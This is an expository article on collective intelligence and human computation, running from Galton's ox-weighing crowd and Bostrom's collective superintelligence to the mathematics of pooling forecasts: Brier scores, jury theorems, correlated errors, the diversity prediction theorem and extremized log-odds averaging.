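# Collective intelligence and crowd-sourced computation as a route to superhuman problem-solving

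## What it means for a group to outperform its members

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group to solve problems, make estimates or produce work through the joint effort of its members, who may be people, AI models or both. Trivia teams, hospitals, stock markets and the volunteers who write Wikipedia all have it to some degree. Psychologists, economists, biologists and computer scientists study it, mostly in separate literatures. Some researchers also want to organise many members into a system that solves problems or predicts events better than any single member, and perhaps better than any human. Whether a group has succeeded depends on whom it is compared with, because a group can do better than its typical member but worse than its most expert one.

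Definitions of collective intelligence differ in how much they ask of a group. Thomas Malone, who directs a centre for the subject at MIT, asks very little. His definition, which Quinn and Bederson (2011), in *Human Computation*, adopt for their survey, is "groups of individuals doing things collectively that seem intelligent". Families, companies and armies all qualify. *What Is Collective Intelligence?*, a chapter that reviews the field, reports the obvious complaint: on a definition this loose almost any joint action counts, and the term may end up meaning nothing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, ask for much more. In their notation a group shows collective intelligence when

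g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what member i produces alone on problem x, and g is what the group produces when its members interact under some arrangement I. The group has to outperform its best member, not just its average one.

The psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups of two to five people a range of tasks, such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiation, and found that groups good at one task tended to be good at the others. They called the common factor "c", by analogy with the general factor in individual intelligence tests. Other researchers dispute whether the evidence supports it. Even if it does, c compares groups with other groups, so a team with a high c may not do better than its best member.

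Human computation is a narrower idea, in which software assigns pieces of a task to people and combines their results. The modern usage comes from the computer scientist Luis von Ahn, whose 2005 thesis described it as using human processing power on problems that computers could not yet solve. In their 2011 textbook *Human Computation*, Law and von Ahn distinguish it by explicit control, meaning that the system decides which operations people perform, who performs each one and how. This is why Quinn and Bederson exclude Wikipedia, whose authors choose what to write about.

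The practice is much older than the software, and "computer" was once a job title. Law and von Ahn describe three astronomers who divided up the calculation of the path of Halley's Comet in 1758, and a 1938 American project that employed more than 450 people without mathematical skill to compute tables. A mathematician broke the formula into simple steps and wrote them on a sheet for the workers to follow. Sometimes two workers did the same calculation separately and a third compared the results.

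### Where the ambition came from

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) proposed to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. He wanted to improve the combination of a trained person and that person's tools, language and working methods. Much of the report imagines one person at a screen, but late in the report a fictional character called Joe describes colleagues at separate workstations who all edit one shared structure of arguments. Joe reckons that three people working this way are more than three times as effective as one, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without the computers. These figures do not come from an experiment. Engelbart wrote this part as fiction to convey the promise of the idea.

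Von Ahn asked instead what people could do for computers. In a conference abstract, also titled *Human Computation*, he compared the 7 million human-hours spent building the Empire State Building with the billions of hours that people spend each year on computer solitaire. He proposed treating human brains as processors in a distributed system, each doing a small part of a huge computation, with games as the incentive. His best-known system, reCAPTCHA, asked web users to type out distorted words to prove that they were human, and used their answers to transcribe scanned text that software had failed to read. The crowd could get through an archive too large for any single typist, but it did not read any given word better than a careful typist would have.

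"The power of crowds", by Pietro Michelucci of the Human Computation Institute and Janis Dickinson of Cornell University, appeared online in *Science* on 31 December 2015. Its abstract credits reCAPTCHA with 100 million users a day and 13 million digitised articles from the *New York Times*, and it counts Wikipedia as human computation, a looser use of the term than Quinn and Bederson's. Most human computation systems send out tiny tasks and combine the results, according to the summary of the argument in Neuroscience News' *Human-Machine Superintelligence Can Solve the World's Most Dire Problems*. EyeWire, for example, had 165,000 volunteers analysing images to map the neurons of the retina. Michelucci and Dickinson argued that small tasks alone could not deal with "wicked problems" such as climate change and geopolitical conflict, in which many systems interact and solutions have unforeseen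 consequences. They proposed systems in which a computer processes each person's contribution in real time and passes it to the next person to improve or to analyse in another way.

Their examples were modest beside the goal. YardMap, which Cornell launched in 2012, let people map conservation practices on their own land and learn from one another's. Another project planned to join two existing image-analysis systems into one pipeline for Alzheimer's research. Michelucci expected, but had not shown, that it would cut the time to a treatment from decades to a few years. In *Human Computation and Convergence*, Michelucci (2016) presents human computation as a nearer prospect than building superintelligent machines, and he describes wicked problems as having no fixed formulation or definite endpoint. A solution that helps an ecosystem may damage a financial market. Without a fixed problem there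 is no agreed score, so nobody can show that the crowd did better than an individual.

### Collective superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, one of which is a group. The relevant chapter is summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its designers can improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. Bostrom thinks that any of the three could eventually produce the others, so the distinction matters mainly for what each can do directly.

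Collective intelligence works best on problems that people can split into parts and work on in parallel. The reading-group guide illustrates this limit with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also have to spend effort on communication between their members. This reasoning implies that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, though the guide acknowledges that a group often has more varied knowledge than one person. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes complex tasks that need complementary skills, which suit groups, from very simple tasks and those that depend on a rare individual insight, which may suit individuals.

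For Bostrom, a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform all current collective intelligences and other cognitive systems across many very general domains. Large companies do not meet this standard. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* grants that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no one person could, but calls it superintelligent only in a limited sense. Bostrom also sets the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, and remarks that present-day humanity might come close to counting as superintelligent by Pleistocene standards. This makes the term awkward to reason with, since the same system could qualify in one century and not in the next.

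The Microsoft economist Glen Weyl uses a lower standard. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he maintains that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems, and that separating AI from people is what makes it dangerous. He and Bostrom differ largely over what a superintelligence must outperform. Human institutions plainly exceed individuals at many tasks, so they can count as superintelligent if the comparison is with individuals, but not if a superintelligence must vastly exceed institutions too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the higher standard. It describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and lists large collectives of AI agents (language models that act over many steps with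 tools) as one of four possible routes to it.

### Pooling judgements and dividing work

Groups produce a joint result in two basic ways. In the first, called aggregation, every member answers the same question and a stated rule combines the answers into one. For example, ten people guess the weight of an object and someone takes the mean. Each guess is already a complete answer, so combining them is meant only to produce a more accurate one. In the second, members do different pieces of work and someone fits the pieces together. For example, a hospital treats more kinds of illness than any doctor in it could, and the makers of the 1938 tables each computed a few entries.

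Pooling goes wrong when members share the same mistake, because the average keeps it. Divided work goes wrong when a piece is bad or the pieces do not fit together, and one bad step in a long calculation can ruin everything after it. A pooled estimate can be judged by comparing its accuracy with that of the members. If no single member could have attempted the whole of a divided task, the useful comparison is with some other way of getting it done.

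### Scoring a probability

Much of the best evidence on pooling comes from forecasting, where members state probabilities and events later settle the matter. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one forecast it is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

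Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8. If it rains, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost the most. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Over many forecasts one takes the mean. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so comes out twice as large. Some studies still report it that way.)

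Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on eight of the ten days for which a forecaster gave a 0.8 probability of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. Their mean Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If it had rained on only five of those days, the score would have been 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 every day.

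A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains in a town on ten days out of twenty. One forecaster says 0.5 every day, which is perfectly calibrated and earns a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 0.9 on ten days, nine of which turn out wet, and 0.1 on the other ten, one of which turns out wet. The second is just as well calibrated but earns a better score, 0.09, because the Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate wet days from dry ones.

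### Four tests of a group

A claim that a group "outperforms individuals" can mean any of four things, in rough order of difficulty:

1. The group does better than its average member.
2. It does better than its best member, picked beforehand.
3. It does better than any individual, inside the group or outside it.
4. It does better than the best rival system.

A group can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for a long list of events. Ann gives 0.8 to every event that happens and 0.2 to every event that doesn't. Ben and Carl know nothing about the events and give 0.5 to each. The group's forecast is the mean of the three.

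| | Forecast when the event happens | Forecast when it does not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Carl | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average of the members' scores | | | 0.18 |
| Group (mean forecast) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The group's Brier score of 0.16 is better than its members' average of 0.18 but far worse than Ann's. Anyone who had seen Ann's record would have done better to ignore the other two. Beating the average member is almost guaranteed for a group that averages its forecasts, because the Brier score of a mean forecast can never be worse than the average of the members' scores.

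The word "beforehand" in the second test matters because someone will always look best in hindsight. If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, about one of them will probably get all ten right, and nobody could have named that person in advance. Comparing a group with its best member is useful only if a track record or some other sign would have identified that member beforehand. This identification is unnecessary when a computer can grade the answers. In Foldit, a game in which players fold virtual proteins, thousands of people submit solutions and only the very best have exceeded those that machines generate, according to Michelucci. Software checks each structure, so the project can take the best answer without knowing in advance whose it will be.

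The third test is what "superhuman" ordinarily implies. A group of amateurs may beat its best amateur but still lose to a professional. Read literally, the formula from Li and colleagues picks a new best member for every problem, so on a yes-or-no question no group can win if even one member was right. The best individual over a whole run of questions is a more sensible benchmark. The fourth test compares the group with everything else the same money might have bought: a statistical formula, a single AI model with the same computing budget, or the same people organised differently.

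Many published comparisons apply only the first test. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists studies going back to the 1920s, most of which found that groups did better than individuals. In one 1932 study, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. Groups would have some advantage even without cooperation. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, four people chosen at random will include at least one solver 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and the group then needs only to recognise the right answer.

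The company Unanimous AI sells a system in which people pull a marker on a shared screen towards the answer they prefer while software combines the forces. Axios' *The upside of humans — a lot of them* (2018) reports a trial in which eight radiologists used it to look for pneumonia in 50 chest X-rays. The group was 33 per cent more accurate than the radiologists on their own and 22 per cent more accurate than CheXNet, a Stanford AI system of the time. These figures don't show whether the group beat the best of the eight radiologists.

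In another trial, the company gave IQ tests to groups of six to ten randomly selected people. In VentureBeat's *Have we reached peak human?*, a member of the firm writes that the participants averaged 100 alone and 114 together. The writer presents this as a step towards "collective superintelligence", using the phrase far more loosely than Bostrom does. If the members' scores varied as much as the general population's (a standard deviation of 15), the best of six people would average about 119 and the best of ten about 123. A group score of 114 is well above the typical member's score but probably below the strongest member's.

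Even very large AI groups can fail at the same point. Li and colleagues studied MoltBook, a social platform with more than two million AI agents. They planted posts containing problems with known answers, some of them from the difficult exam benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The agents' collective answers were right far less often than those of leading models working alone. Most posts drew no reply. When agents did take part, they often combined scattered information correctly, which suggests that the problem was too little interaction rather than a lack of ability.

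## How pooling cancels errors, and why shared errors limit it

In the most famous example of a crowd's success, about 800 people at a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the best guesses. The statistician Francis Galton later analysed the 787 usable cards. His *Vox Populi* (1907) gives the median guess (the middle one when all are put in order) as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb, so the median was 0.8 per cent too high.

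Both figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 lb and the median guess was 1,208 lb. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's weight. Galton had left the mean out of the article and supplied it only after a reader of *Nature* raised the matter. He distrusted averages because they give "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness", according to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of him.

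Half the guesses fell between 1,162 and 1,236 lb, so the mean was much more accurate than a typical guess. The winner also guessed 1,197 lb, so the mean only tied with the best guess, but nobody could have named the winner in advance. The median was less accurate, but Galton's table of percentiles implies that it still beat nearly nine entrants in ten. The entrants, who included butchers and farmers, were not a random sample of the public, and Galton thought that the fee had kept practical jokers away.

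### Bias and scatter

Each guess is the true value plus an error, and the error has two parts. Every member shares the bias, b. The rest, eᵢ, differs from one member to the next and averages zero in the long run:

guess of member i = true value + b + eᵢ

Suppose an ox looks heavier than it is, so people tend to guess 50 lb too high. Averaging a thousand guesses leaves that 50 lb error intact. The remaining errors cancel because some people guess too high and others too low. If these errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of N guesses has a standard deviation of σ/√N. Pearson put the standard deviation of the Plymouth guesses at about 62 lb. An unbiased crowd of 787 independent guessers would therefore typically miss by about 2 lb (62/√787), so a perfect score was partly luck.

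Adding members to a biased crowd can make its mean guess less likely to fall near the truth. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 105 students at the University of São Paulo how many candies were in a jar. The jar held 636, and the students' mean guess was 531, or 16.5 per cent too low. The researchers then drew thousands of smaller groups at random from the same guesses. The mean guess of groups of five came within 5 per cent of the truth 14 per cent of the time, more often than for any other group size. Groups of 20 or more were less likely to come that close than a single student picked at random, because the means of larger groups clustered more tightly around 531. When 139 students estimated the length of a paper strip, their mean was only 1.8 per cent too low, and accuracy kept improving as groups grew.

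### Majority votes

When a question has only two possible answers, people usually pool their opinions by majority vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties).

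For eleven voters, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of the probabilities that exactly six, seven, and so on up to eleven of them are right. The table gives this chance for several group sizes.

| Members | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 10,001 | almost 100% | 98% | almost 0% |

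*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that the number of voters needed for a given reliability grows with 1/(p − ½)², where p is each voter's chance of being right. Voters who are right 51 per cent of the time beat chance by a tenth as much as voters who are right 60 per cent of the time, so a group needs about a hundred times as many of them to be right 98 per cent of the time.

If each voter is less than 50 per cent likely to be right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If 60 per cent of people wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a large poll will give the wrong answer almost every time, while one person picked at random has a 40 per cent chance of being right. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that one should not apply the theorem without specific evidence that the voters are competent, though it can still hold if the more competent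 voters are given more weight.

Real voters also differ in ability. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), the majority of a very large group will still almost certainly be right if the members' average competence exceeds one half. This is much less certain for a small group. If one member is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 79 per cent of the time, which is better than their average of 70 per cent but worse than the best member alone.

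Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, jurors hear the same witnesses, share a language and habits of thought, and sit in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

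Suppose that in three-quarters of trials the evidence points the right way, and each juror is right 70 per cent of the time. In the other quarter a convincing witness is lying, and each juror is right only 30 per cent of the time. Within each kind of trial the jurors err independently. Overall each juror is right 60 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), as in the second column of the table. But a majority of eleven such jurors is right only 71 per cent of the time, and a majority of a million would be right 75 per cent of the time, because it would be wrong in every trial with a lying witness. Shared evidence lowers the limit on the majority's accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, even though the correlation between any two jurors' being right is only 0.125.

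Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more realistic jury theorem, and summarise its conclusion as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". They replace Condorcet's condition on competence with a weaker one, roughly that helpful circumstances are more common than equally misleading ones. But Aksu shows that a shared cause caps a crowd's accuracy only if it can push the voters below chance. If a lying witness merely cut each juror's accuracy from 70 to 55 per cent, a large enough jury would still almost always be right.

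### How many members a group is really worth

Averages of numerical estimates are less forgiving, and any positive correlation limits them. Suppose there is no bias, every member's error has variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and the errors of any two members have correlation r. To find the variance of the average, one adds up N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ², then divides by N²:

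variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

If M members were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/M. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent members:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
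| Upper limit | none | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If the correlation between members' errors, r, is 0.2, ten members count as 3.6 independent ones and a hundred count as 4.8. The limit is 1/r, so a group with this correlation can never count as more than five independent members, however large it is. The formula behind these figures comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to correct for samples of similar people. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to teams of AI agents.

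Even a tiny correlation between errors matters in a large crowd. If the errors at Plymouth had a correlation of just 0.01, the mean of the 787 guesses was only as accurate as the mean of 89 independent ones, and would typically have missed by 6 or 7 lb instead of 2. Guesses about one ox cannot show whether the errors were correlated. A correlation becomes visible only over many questions, when the members' errors repeatedly go the same way.

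Averaging removes neither bias nor correlated errors, and the two need different remedies. A bias goes in the same direction each time, so anyone with a record of past guesses can estimate it and subtract it. This doesn't work for correlated errors, which may be too high on one question and too low on the next. Reducing them requires finding members who make different mistakes. Cutting r from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the limit from the equivalent of five independent members to ten, while adding members at r = 0.2 can't raise it above five.

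### The diversity prediction theorem

The social scientist Scott Page has made the case for varied groups with an identity that he calls the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of guesses about one quantity,

crowd's squared error = average member's squared error − diversity

The crowd's guess is the mean of the members' guesses, and diversity is the variance of those guesses, their average squared distance from the mean. A member's error is the difference between the member's guess and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives the diversity, the crowd's squared error and a cross term. The cross term is zero because differences from a mean add up to zero, so the members' average squared error equals the crowd's squared error plus the diversity.

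Suppose the true value is 100 and three members guess 90, 110 and 130. The mean is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The members' squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. Their squared distances from the mean are 400, 0 and 400, which average 266.7. The difference between these averages is 100, which equals the crowd's squared error, in line with the theorem. The crowd does much better than its average member but ties with its best two, who are each off by 10.

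Because diversity is never negative, the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average of its members' squared errors. For the same reason, a mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the members' scores. This is a reason to average when nobody knows who the experts are, but it doesn't guarantee that the result will be accurate or that the crowd will beat most of its members.

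Readers often draw a stronger conclusion, that making a group more diverse will make it more accurate. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, for example, wrote that one more unit of diversity reduces the crowd's error by as much as one more unit of average ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), which is mainly an attack on a separate theorem about groups searching for solutions, calls this a mathematical mistake. The terms of the identity cannot vary one at a time. Any change in the guesses that alters the diversity will usually alter the average error as well, and the identity holds whatever happens to the crowd. Changing one guess in the example shows this:

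| Guesses (truth = 100) | Average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 110, 130 | 366.7 | 266.7 | 100 |
| 90, 70, 130 | 633.3 | 622.2 | 11.1 |
| 90, 110, 160 | 1,266.7 | 866.7 | 400 |

Both changes more than double the diversity, but replacing 110 with 70 brings the crowd's estimate closer to the truth, while replacing 130 with 160 takes it further away. Diversity helps if the members' average accuracy stays the same, because the spread can then grow only if their errors overlap less. Whether a more varied group of people would keep the same average accuracy is an empirical question.

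### Testing crowds on economic forecasts

The physicist José Fontanari and several co-authors looked for evidence in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs this survey, which has gathered economists' quarterly forecasts of American output, unemployment and other indicators since 1968. The economists do not see one another's answers before replying.

In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) treated each set of economists' forecasts of one indicator for one quarter as a separate contest, which gave them 8,650 contests. The mean forecast beat every economist in 1.7 per cent of the contests and most of them in 66.8 per cent. In one contest, 85 per cent of the 39 economists beat the mean because four had made extreme forecasts that pulled it away from the true value.

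The figure of 1.7 per cent looks worse than it is. The contests on national output had about 37 entrants on average, so an economist picked at random would come first only about 3 per cent of the time. To come first, the crowd has to be closer than whichever economist is luckiest that quarter. The figure of 66.8 per cent is harder to explain away, because it means that in a third of the contests at least half the economists did at least as well as the crowd.

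Reia and Fontanari also found that when forecasts of national output were more spread out, the crowd's error tended to be larger, the opposite of what we would expect if more diversity meant more accuracy. The correlation between spread and error was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead.

Economists disagree more and make larger errors in quarters that are hard to predict, so the link between disagreement and error does not mean that a more varied panel would forecast worse. The link was stronger when Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose errors were independent and unbiased. Disagreement among forecasters is therefore a sign of a difficult question, whether or not pooling works well.

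The simulation is more useful for measuring how much error the real economists shared. The simulated forecasters had the same spread as the real ones in each contest, but their guesses were centred on the true value. The mean of the simulated guesses beat every member in 16.3 per cent of the contests and most members in 99.8 per cent. In 85 per cent of the contests, the real crowd was further from the truth than independent, unbiased forecasters would plausibly have been. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the economists were biased. But their test also assumes independence, so a recession that surprised everyone would produce the same result. Either way, the economists shared errors that averaging could not remove.

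Nobre and Fontanari looked for a link between spread and error in their student experiments and found little or none. They mainly criticised the accuracy of crowds. The mean guess beat 70 per cent of the students on the candies and 85 per cent on the paper strip. When the students estimated the number of pages in a 784-page book, the mean was 28.4 per cent too low and beat only 63 per cent of them. Both papers conclude that crowds have their reputation because people retell the story of the ox and forget the failures.

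*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) extended the survey work to 15,455 contests and measured the size of the errors. The crowd was off by about 20 per cent on average, and an economist picked at random by about 22 per cent. The winners were off by 15 per cent, but they could be identified only afterwards. A standard statistical method that extrapolates from past values was available beforehand, but it was off by 31 per cent.

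The drop from 22 to 20 per cent is small for a panel that averaged 35 economists. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 1.2 independent members would be enough to cut the typical error by that proportion, because (22/20)² is 1.21. The formula for the effective number then gives an error correlation of about 0.8. This estimate is rough because a few contests with enormous errors affect the averages, and because the calculation counts any bias as correlation. But it suggests that the economists had most of their error in common.

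### How far the charge of selective attention holds

In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions to 1,707 online workers. The questions covered 50 subjects, including dog breeds, calorie counts, film ratings and the populations of countries. To avoid hand-picked examples, student volunteers found a list of possible questions for each subject, such as all the countries in the world, and drew 20 from it at random. The selection was not completely blind, because the researchers used small pilot tests to check that the questions were of suitable difficulty. They took the crowd's answer to be the median for each numerical question and the most popular choice for each multiple-choice question.

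On a single question, the crowd's advantage was modest, much as in the economists' survey. It ranked on average at the 66th percentile of respondents for numerical questions and at the 60th for multiple choice. (A median always does at least as well as half the members, so the crowd could not rank below the 50th percentile on numerical questions.) When the researchers scored everyone over all 20 questions in a subject, the crowd rose to the 86th and 87th percentiles.

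The crowd rose in rank because individuals were inconsistent. Someone who beat it on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd was seldom far wrong. Reia and Fontanari scored each contest separately, which hides this advantage because a different third or half of the members may beat the crowd each time, so few may beat it over a long run. A percentile rank also does not show how large the advantage is. If members make nearly the same errors, a crowd could outrank most of them while being only slightly more accurate.

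The charge of selective attention is therefore fair against the belief that crowds are usually as accurate as the one at Plymouth, but much weaker against averaging as a default when nobody knows whom to trust. Even over 20 questions, about one respondent in seven did better than the crowd, and whether anyone could have identified them beforehand depended on the subject. Hardly anyone was reliably good at guessing the retail prices of products, and the crowd outperformed nearly all respondents. In estimating the populations of countries, some people consistently did well and stayed ahead of the crowd, so their earlier answers would have helped to identify them.

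## Rules for combining probability estimates

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Depending on what each of them knows, the best single forecast for the group could be 0.70, 0.85, 0.93 or even less than 0.5. Unlike a guess at a fixed quantity, such as the weight of an ox, a probability also reflects how much evidence the forecaster has seen. If all three lean towards yes for different reasons, their combined evidence is stronger than any one forecaster's, so the best forecast can be higher than all three.

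### The mean and the median

The most common rule is the mean:

p̂ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here the mean gives 0.70. The mean makes sense if the members have all seen the same evidence and differ only through random errors in judging it, because averaging tends to cancel those errors. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, find this assumption implausible for real forecasters, who use different information or attend to different parts of it.

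When members have different evidence, the mean is usually too cautious. In the earlier example of two perfectly calibrated rain forecasters, one says 0.5 and the other says 0.9 on ten of the days. Their mean forecast for those days is 0.7, but it rains on nine of them. Satopää and Ungar (2015) show in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that no weighted average of differing forecasts makes the best use of the members' information.

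The median (for an even number of members, the mean of the middle two forecasts) is also 0.70 here. If the third forecaster had said 0.99 instead of 0.8, the mean would have risen to 0.76 and the median would have stayed at 0.70. The median's resistance to extreme forecasts protects the group from a careless member but underuses the knowledge of a lone member who has good reason to be confident. Neither rule is clearly better in general. When Siqueira Neto and Fontanari compared them on economic forecasts, the median was more accurate 50.4 per cent of the time.

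### Averaging log-odds

The log-odds of a probability are

L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

They are zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The third rule averages the members' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

L̂ = [L(p₁) + … + L(p_N)] / N, and p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−L̂))

The log-odds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. Their average is 0.88, which converts to a probability of 0.71, close to the mean because none of the forecasts is extreme. Forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.999 have a mean of 0.77, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.94. Averaging log-odds therefore suits groups whose members express near-certainty only when strong evidence justifies it. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and would override all the others, so Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar replaced such forecasts with 0.001 and 0.999.

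The main attraction of log-odds is that independent evidence adds up on this scale. Suppose all members start from the same prior probability p₀, and each then sees separate evidence. (Separate means that, once we know whether the event happens, one member's evidence tells us nothing more about another's.) Bayes' rule then gives

L(p̂) = L(p₀) + [L(p₁) − L(p₀)] + … + [L(p_N) − L(p₀)]

Each bracketed term is the contribution of one member's evidence. With a prior of 0.5, L(p₀) is zero and the formula adds the members' log-odds. In the example the sum is 2.64, which corresponds to odds of 14 to 1, so the group's forecast should be 0.93.

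Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether to average them or to add up the evidence behind them. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If a coin drawn at random is flipped and lands heads, the probability that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. Two forecasters who saw the same flip would both say 2/3, and the group's answer should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin and both saw heads, each would still say 2/3, but the group's answer should be 4/5.

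### Extremizing

Most groups fall somewhere between these cases, with evidence that partly overlaps. Extremizing moves the pooled forecast away from 0.5 to allow for this. The usual version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a greater than 1:

L(p̂) = a × [L(p₁) + … + L(p_N)] / N

With a = 2, the combined estimate in the example is 0.85. With a = 3, the number of members, it is 0.93, which is correct when the members have separate evidence.

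*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) offers two justifications. The first is that the probability scale ends at 0 and 1, so a person whose considered judgement is 0.95 can err upwards by at most 0.05 but downwards by much more. Random errors therefore pull the mean towards 0.5. This does not affect the median or, arguably, the average of log-odds.

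The second justification applies to all three rules. Sensible forecasters know they have seen only part of the evidence, so they forecast cautiously. If ten forecasters have each seen a different tenth of the evidence, their combined forecast need not be as cautious. Ten forecasts of 0.6, based on separate evidence and a prior of 0.5, together justify a forecast of 0.98.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, proposed a statistical model with one parameter, *a*. The model treats each member's log-odds as the log-odds of an ideal forecast divided by *a*, plus a random error. Averaging the members' log-odds reduces the random errors, and multiplying the average by *a* corrects for excess caution. This rule outperformed several common alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

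Choosing an extremizing factor because it worked on past questions risks overfitting it to those questions. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden instead derived one mathematically. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, explains that their factor approaches about 1.73 as the group grows. It gives the best worst-case guarantee, provided that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. Neyman and Roughgarden proved this for estimates of quantities. Sevilla applies it to log-odds, which is a plausible extension that they did not prove.

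### How much evidence the members share

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar modelled the overlap directly. They imagine a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each member sees a share δ of the pool, and any two members have a proportion λ of their evidence in common. The model uses the normal curve instead of log-odds. Write z(p) for the point on the standard normal curve that has an area p to its left, and z̄ for the members' average. Then

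z(p̂) = α × z̄, where α = γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ) and γ = N / [1 + (N − 1)λ]

The expression for γ is the formula for the effective number of independent members, with shared evidence in place of correlated errors. For forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, z̄ is 0.54. If each member has seen a fifth of the pool (δ = 0.2), the group's forecast depends on the overlap as follows:

| Evidence that any two members share | γ | α | Group forecast |
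|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Three-quarters | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Half | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| A quarter | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| None | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.99 |

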